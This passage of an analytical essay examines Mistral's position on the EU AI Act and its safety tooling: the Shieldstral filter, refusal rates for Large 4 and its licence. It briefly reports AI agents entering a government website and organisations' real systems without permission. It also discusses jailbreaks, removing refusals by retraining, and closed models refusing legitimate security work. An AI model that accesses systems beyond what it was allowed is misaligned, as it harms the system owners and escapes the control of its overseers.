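The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, attacked the distinction between models and applications. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, it pointed out that companies sell access to models and so treat them as products. It also argued that choices about a model's data and design affect every application built on it. For example, application makers cannot fully remove a bias that a model has learned from its training data. Mensch's claim about market pressure is a partial reply, since customers might move to a less biased model. The institute doubted that they could, because a few companies dominate the market.

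Both the institute and Bareis objected that the governments' plan would move costs from a few model makers to thousands of smaller firms that know less about the model. The European Digital SME Alliance had raised the same concern on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. This weakens the claim that Mistral's position protected small European companies. It would have protected the very few that trained foundation models, but far more of them built applications.

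The critics were less accurate about enforcement. Model cards would have been compulsory, and sanctions could have followed later, but the Future of Life Institute described the plan as exempting foundation models entirely, and Bareis wrote that it had no mechanism for sanctions. The better criticism is that model makers would have written the cards themselves, with no independent testing, and that a company could have broken the code for years before the EU agreed on a penalty.

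Open Future supports open-source AI, but its *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) rejected the three governments' plan and called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. It agreed that independent developers could not meet the Parliament's demands, and had proposed lighter rules together with Hugging Face, GitHub and others. Under that proposal, basic transparency and documentation requirements would apply to every foundation model, since well-run open projects meet them anyway. The remaining requirements would apply only to models used at scale by organisations with more resources.

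Asking for lighter rules on open models is different from asking for no rules on any model, though either would have helped Mistral. The case for lighter rules depends on what open developers already disclose and can afford. Mensch's principle that a model is a neutral tool applies to closed models too, so it implies that the EU should not regulate OpenAI's GPT-4 either.

### The rules the EU adopted

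The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and puts duties on everyone who makes them available in the EU. The Act therefore went against Mensch's principle of regulating uses rather than technology, though in practice he kept much of what he wanted.

| Rule in the adopted Act | Model makers bound by it | Compared with Mensch's position |
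|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities | All except makers of qualifying open-source models | Contrary, but close to the model cards that the three governments accepted |
| Give application makers documents on the model's capabilities and limits | All except makers of qualifying open-source models | Contrary, although it helps application makers do the job he assigned to them |
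| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | All, including makers of open-source models | Contrary; he wanted to protect trade secrets |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack | Makers of models with systemic risk, including open-source ones | Contrary, and the part he and O criticised most |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | No general duty | What he wanted |

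The last row matters most for the dispute over Mistral 7B. The Parliament wanted model makers to design their models to prevent illegal content, but this did not become a general duty. A maker of a model with systemic risk may have to build in refusals to reduce that risk, but other makers may still release a model that answers almost anything. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) lists mandatory basic safety standards among the things the Act lacks, and notes that Mistral released a more powerful open model, Mixtral 8x7B, two days after the deal.

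To qualify for the open-source exemption, a model maker must use a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It loses the exemption if it charges for the model or forbids commercial use. Mistral 7B's Apache licence qualifies. Application makers depend most on themselves when they run an open-weight model, yet the exemption frees its maker from giving them the documents that customers of a closed model receive. The required public information need not include safety tests, so the Act would not have required the disclosure Röttger wanted.

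Systemic risk is a risk that comes from the most advanced AI capabilities and could affect the whole EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). By this estimate, a model with Mistral 7B's 7.3 billion parameters would exceed the threshold only after training on about 230 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as Meta used for Llama 2. A maker can contest the presumption, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk if, for example, they have very many business users.

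Mensch considered such thresholds a misdirected burden that favours companies with large legal teams. O told the inquiry that they make no sense when the uses are harmless, and gave the example of Météo-France studying clouds. The rule would not apply to a model that only studies clouds, because it is not general-purpose. O's complaint is stronger for a general model sold only for harmless work. But a company that publishes the weights cannot restrict its model to harmless work, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues that systemic risks by nature extend beyond one use. The analysis does accept another criticism, that the threshold will become less suitable as smaller models become more capable.

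O also said that a company must seek authorisation above the threshold, but the Act requires it to notify the Commission, which is much less demanding.

Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable" for Mistral in an interview with *Le Monde* that Corporate Europe Observatory quoted in March 2024. Critics took the remark as proof that lobbying had removed much of the law's substance. It may also mean that the duties cost less than the open letter had predicted, since Mistral, by Mensch's account, already evaluated and documented its models. On 4 March 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* that Mensch still found the Act premature and too focused on technology, but thought it was "in a workable state" and saw fragmented markets as a bigger problem.

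### Who owes what in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Mistral 7B, have until August 2027 to comply. A model maker can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which Mistral has signed.

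The rules for high-risk uses, by contrast, have been delayed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), less than a week before most of those rules were due to apply. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products such as machinery have until 2 August 2028 (Loyens & Loeff, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*). The amendments kept the rules for general-purpose models in place (DLA Piper, 2026) and widened the AI Office's enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

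For now, the EU can enforce duties on model makers but not the main duties on high-risk applications, the reverse of what Mensch proposed. The market pressure he was counting on depends on those application rules, so the delay removes much of it. O, who now runs a company that makes educational AI for children, told the inquiry that he regretted the postponement even though the rules would not benefit his business.

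One new rule does apply to uses. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Narayanan and Kapoor originally made exceptions for the same two kinds of content.

An application maker that alters a model can take on the model maker's duties, but rarely does. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, it takes them on when the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. The duties then cover only the alteration. Training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, so a person who does it and republishes the weights would not normally become a provider under the Act. But an application maker that puts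 a model to a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little it has changed the model.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, not the Act, partly decides who compensates an injured person. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data without proving negligence. A person harmed by a defective chatbot could sue the application maker. If the application maker had built in a model whose defect made the chatbot defective, the person could also sue the model maker. The model maker has a defence if the fault lay in the chatbot's design or the application maker's instructions.

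This is close to the shared responsibility that Mensch's critics wanted, but it may not cover open-weight models. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product is still liable for the software's defects, but the original developer is not. The exclusion clearly covers a hobbyist's model, but it is less clear whether it covers a free model from a company that earns money from related services. No court has yet had to decide that question.

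## What Mistral has supplied and built in since 2023

In 2023 Mensch accepted that Mistral should supply application makers with tools for adding guardrails, but he did not accept that it should build refusals into its models. By late 2026 the company was doing both.

### The moderation API

On 7 November 2024, thirteen months after Mensch's remarks, Mistral (2024) released a moderation API, an online service that checks text for harmful content. The company said that "system level guardrails are critical to protecting downstream deployments", which fits Mensch's view that application makers are responsible for guardrails. Mistral already used the service to moderate its chatbot, Le Chat.

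The service runs a language model that Mistral trained to recognise nine kinds of content: sexual material, hate and discrimination, violence and threats, dangerous and criminal content, self-harm, personal information, and tailored advice on health, finance or law. It can classify a text on its own or classify the last message of a conversation using the earlier messages as context. A question such as "how many should I take?" may be routine or alarming depending on what came before.

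Each category gets a score, and the application maker decides how high a score to tolerate. In its documentation, Mistral gives the example of an application with a threshold of 0.1 for both sexual content and self-harm. The application blocks a message that scores 0.3 for sexual content and 0.05 for self-harm, because exceeding one threshold is enough. Mistral has since replaced this version with one that separates dangerous from criminal content and adds a category for jailbreaks.

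Mistral reported the classifier's accuracy only on an internal test set. The service also requires application makers to send text to Mistral, which is awkward for a bank or hospital that chose an open-weight model to keep its data in-house.

### Shieldstral

Shieldstral, which Mistral released on 4 August 2026, avoids that problem. It is an open-weight filter with 3 billion parameters that application makers run themselves. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it can run on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. It has the same Apache 2.0 licence as Mistral 7B.

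The application maker writes each Shieldstral policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" The filter receives this question, a note on context and strictness, and the text or image to judge. It has no fixed list of harms because, Mistral argues, the same text can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity researchers and harmful on a mental health platform, so no single set of categories is correct. Mensch had relied on the same idea in 2023.

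A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, which it converts into a probability. Shieldstral uses only the raw scores for "yes" and "no", here z_yes and z_no. The technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), defines the safety score s as:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 20%, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Mistral flags anything above 0.5 in its tests, but an application maker can choose a stricter or looser threshold.

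Mistral trained the filter on about 54 million examples. To teach it to check only the policy it is asked about, instead of flagging anything unpleasant, Mistral had another language model rewrite harmless texts so that they broke one policy but not a similar one. For instance, the filter should answer "no" when asked whether a text about a kidnapping describes deliberate physical harm.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. A filter scores well only if it catches most texts that break the policy and flags few others, and a perfect filter would score 100%. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reported these scores from Mistral's tests.

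| Filter | Parameters | Standard text tests | New or altered policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 billion | 84.9% | 94.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Safety (Nvidia) | 4 billion | 83.3% | 91.8% |

Shieldstral averaged 83.8% on images, with or without text, ahead of every rival Mistral tested. The two filters that beat it on new policies generate reasoning text before answering, which takes more computing time.

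These results are good for a small model, but Mistral wrote the test of new policies itself, and ten of the test's twelve broad classes have rough counterparts in the training data. Performance also varies by test. On one multilingual set of prompts, Shieldstral scored 70.3% and Nemotron scored 86.1%, according to Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*. Mistral also warns in the card that disguised text and very long documents make the filter less reliable.

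Shieldstral largely answers the objection that application makers who use another company's filter also adopt that company's definition of harm. They can now write their own definition, although the filter's interpretation of a word such as "violence" still depends on data that Mistral chose. Mistral has therefore kept its promise to supply tools, though rather late for the first users of Mistral 7B.

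### Commitments to governments

Mistral has also accepted duties as a model maker. On 21 May 2024 the UK government named it among 16 companies that had agreed to voluntary commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Such a framework explains how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

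In December 2025, ten months after the French summit, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, still listed Mistral among the signatories that had not published a framework. Lack of resources is a weak excuse, because Cohere and Naver, which are also much smaller than Google or Microsoft, had published theirs.

Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Mistral as a signatory but does not say when it signed. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are relevant to all model makers, and its chapter on safety and security only to makers of models with systemic risk.

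Mistral's newest large model, Mistral Large 4, may fall under that last chapter. It uses about 50 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the usual estimate its training would pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations at about 33 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large model today. Mistral had not yet published a detailed technical report when it released the weights, according to Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

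Mistral still discloses little about its training data. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data and quoted its help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." An application maker, even one with good filters, therefore cannot check what dangerous material a model has learned from.

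### Independent safety grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has graded two Mistral models from late 2024 with and without an added filter. It sent each system hazardous prompts, on subjects from suicide to weapons, and used other AI models to decide which responses broke its rules. A system's grade depends on how its rate of rule-breaking responses compares with that of a reference built from the two best small open-weight models. "Fair" means 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate, "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times, and "Very Good" means less than half.

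MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rated Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B both "Fair" without a filter and "Good" with one on their output. Its *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* rated Mistral Large with the filter "Very Good".

This independently supports Mensch's claim that guardrails added later work, but the grades are so coarse that the move from "Fair" to "Good" could mean a slight reduction in bad responses or a sixfold one. Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B earned "Very Good" in English with no added filter listed, so a model maker could build in more caution than Mistral had. MLCommons used artificial single prompts and did not test long conversations.

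The grades cannot be carried over to Mistral's current models. For Large 4, Mistral published a safety figure of its own.

### Mistral Large 4: two statements about refusals

On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, which ran on Mistral's servers. The model has about a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Mistral 7B. Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities access to the same model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities" so that they could test it in realistic conditions. On 29 October, it released the weights of an improved version, which anyone can download and run (Reuters, *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users*, 2026).

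When Mistral announced the preview, it argued that refusals imposed by a provider "can block legitimate vulnerability research and incident response", and that open weights would let organisations do advanced security work "under their own policies". When it released the weights, Mistral advertised the model's "built-in guardrails" and an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cyber requests.

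Mistral's argument that some providers are overcautious is reasonable. Defenders often need to prove that a security flaw is real by making the software fail before they repair it, but an attacker could make the same request. Mistral's preview scored 82% on a test in which a model must reproduce a real flaw and then patch it. According to Mistral, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task.

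The two statements can both be true, because an organisation with Large 4's weights can retrain the model to suit its own policy and remove its refusals, which a customer of a closed model cannot do. Mistral can therefore ship a cautious default without imposing it on anyone. But this differs from the approach Mensch recommended in 2023, when he said the safest course was to build a model with no limits and add the refusals afterwards.

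Mistral itself measured the refusal rate, using the cyber-related prompts in three public test sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks using software tools, while the other two consist mainly of harmful requests for text. Mistral compared Large 4 only with other open-weight models.

| Model | Malicious cyber requests refused |
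|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, released weights | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

The gap between Large 4 and DeepSeek's model is large enough to matter, but Large 4's lead over Kimi K3 may not be, since the cyber portions of these sets are small. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, and only one category covers malware and hacking. All three sets are also public, so any model maker can train against similar prompts. Even at a rate of 96.6%, about one malicious request in thirty gets through, which is poor protection against an attacker who can keep rewording requests.

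Mistral also states that the model handles legitimate security work "without unnecessary refusals". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the released version scored 79% on CyberGym-E2E, a test of finding, reproducing and patching real flaws. The preview scored 82% on what appears to be the same test, so the extra caution reduced performance only slightly, if at all.

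All these figures describe the weights as Mistral shipped them. Mistral has not measured how often a copy refuses after someone has trained the refusals away. Such retraining is harder for Large 4 than it was for Mistral 7B because of Large 4's size. The standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 processors just to run. But a criminal group could rent those, or wait for someone else to publish an altered copy.

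Antipov (2026) reports in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* that Mistral acknowledged Large 4 could help with real attacks, although the model refused attempts on live targets in the requests Mistral observed. The company planned to strengthen the safeguards over the following months. Cornelißen points out that people who run the weights themselves will benefit only if they install the new versions, which an attacker has no reason to do.

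Mistral is also preparing a separate version for security testing, including simulated attacks. It will give this version only to vetted corporate partners, who may use it only on their own systems or on systems whose owners have explicitly consented. The model maker therefore decides who may have its most sensitive product and for what purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a model is a neutral tool, but it makes sense if some capabilities are dangerous in the wrong hands, whatever the application.

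### What the licence restricts

Large 4 is released under a modified version of the MIT licence, another standard open-source licence. According to Cornelißen, anyone may use, alter, further train and redistribute the model, commercially or not, except that companies selling access to models as a service need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. A company that builds Large 4 into a particular feature of its own product does not need one, and Mistral attaches no further conditions to such products.

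The restriction therefore depends on a company's business, not on how much harm a use might do. Mistral itself sells access to Large 4, at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, and the clause protects Mistral from hosts that would offer the same model for less.

Mistral could use these separate licences for safety too. Few people can run a model this large on their own equipment, so many will depend on a host, and a licence could require hosts to meet the kind of monitoring standards that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed. The terms Cornelißen describes, like the Apache licence in 2023, do not require application makers to add guardrails, even though Mistral was evidently willing to write a condition to protect its revenue.

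### Leaving cyberattack material out of training

A model maker that worries about hacking can leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data instead of relying on refusals, which are easier to remove.

A model that refuses to use a skill still has it, so a little retraining can bring the skill back. Restoring missing knowledge takes more work, because someone must first find suitable material and then train the model on it. But much hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which would survive if hacking knowledge were kept out of the model, and defenders would also lose whatever the model lost. Mistral instead used the three weeks between preview and release to make Large 4 better at security work.

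Attackers do not depend on open weights. When Mistral announced the preview, it wrote that attackers increasingly jailbreak closed models, and it argued that defenders need equally strong systems that don't refuse the same requests.

An open model can also help attackers. Once they have trained it not to refuse, they don't need a jailbreak, and no provider can see their requests or close their accounts. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends partly on how quickly organisations fix the flaws such a model finds.

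### Mensch on his rivals in 2026

Mensch has continued to criticise companies that call for stricter rules. In June, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported that he had accused American competitors of "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing). In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation only to stop others from catching up. Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reported that in September Mistral accused some companies of using the moment to strengthen their market position.

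Later that month he told CNBC that the American debate about safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). An OpenAI agent had recently entered an Australian government website without permission, and Anthropic had described three cases in which its models got into organisations' real systems during tests.

The accusation of negligence may be consistent with his 2023 position, because OpenAI and Anthropic were operating those agents themselves and he could hold them responsible as the parties in control of the application. His explanation of the danger is harder to reconcile with that position. He said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect" and that companies need systems to contain them. A programming language does not behave like that. If a model can act in ways that the company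 using it does not expect, that company needs the model maker to have tested the model's behaviour and published the results.

Mensch said Mistral gives the businesses it works with systems for monitoring their agents. Such monitoring is a system-level guardrail and fits his promise to supply tools. Mistral also has a commercial reason to place safety at the system level, since it offers customers monitoring along with custom models they can run themselves.

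Each side stands to gain from the policy it favours. OpenAI and Anthropic could bear costly rules for model makers more easily than a smaller rival could, and limits on open weights would remove cheaper competitors to their closed models. Mistral depends on being free to publish weights, and it is trying to catch up and has no plans to slow down. Mensch called the American lead "not extremely large", but Cornelißen reports that Mistral's Large 4 scored 26 points on one independent index of general ability when the leading model scored 59.

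These interests are a reason to check each company's claims, but they don't show that any of the claims are false. The day before Mensch's interview, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards. Cancelling a product would be an unusual way to strengthen a market position, but a company might also do this after being careless.
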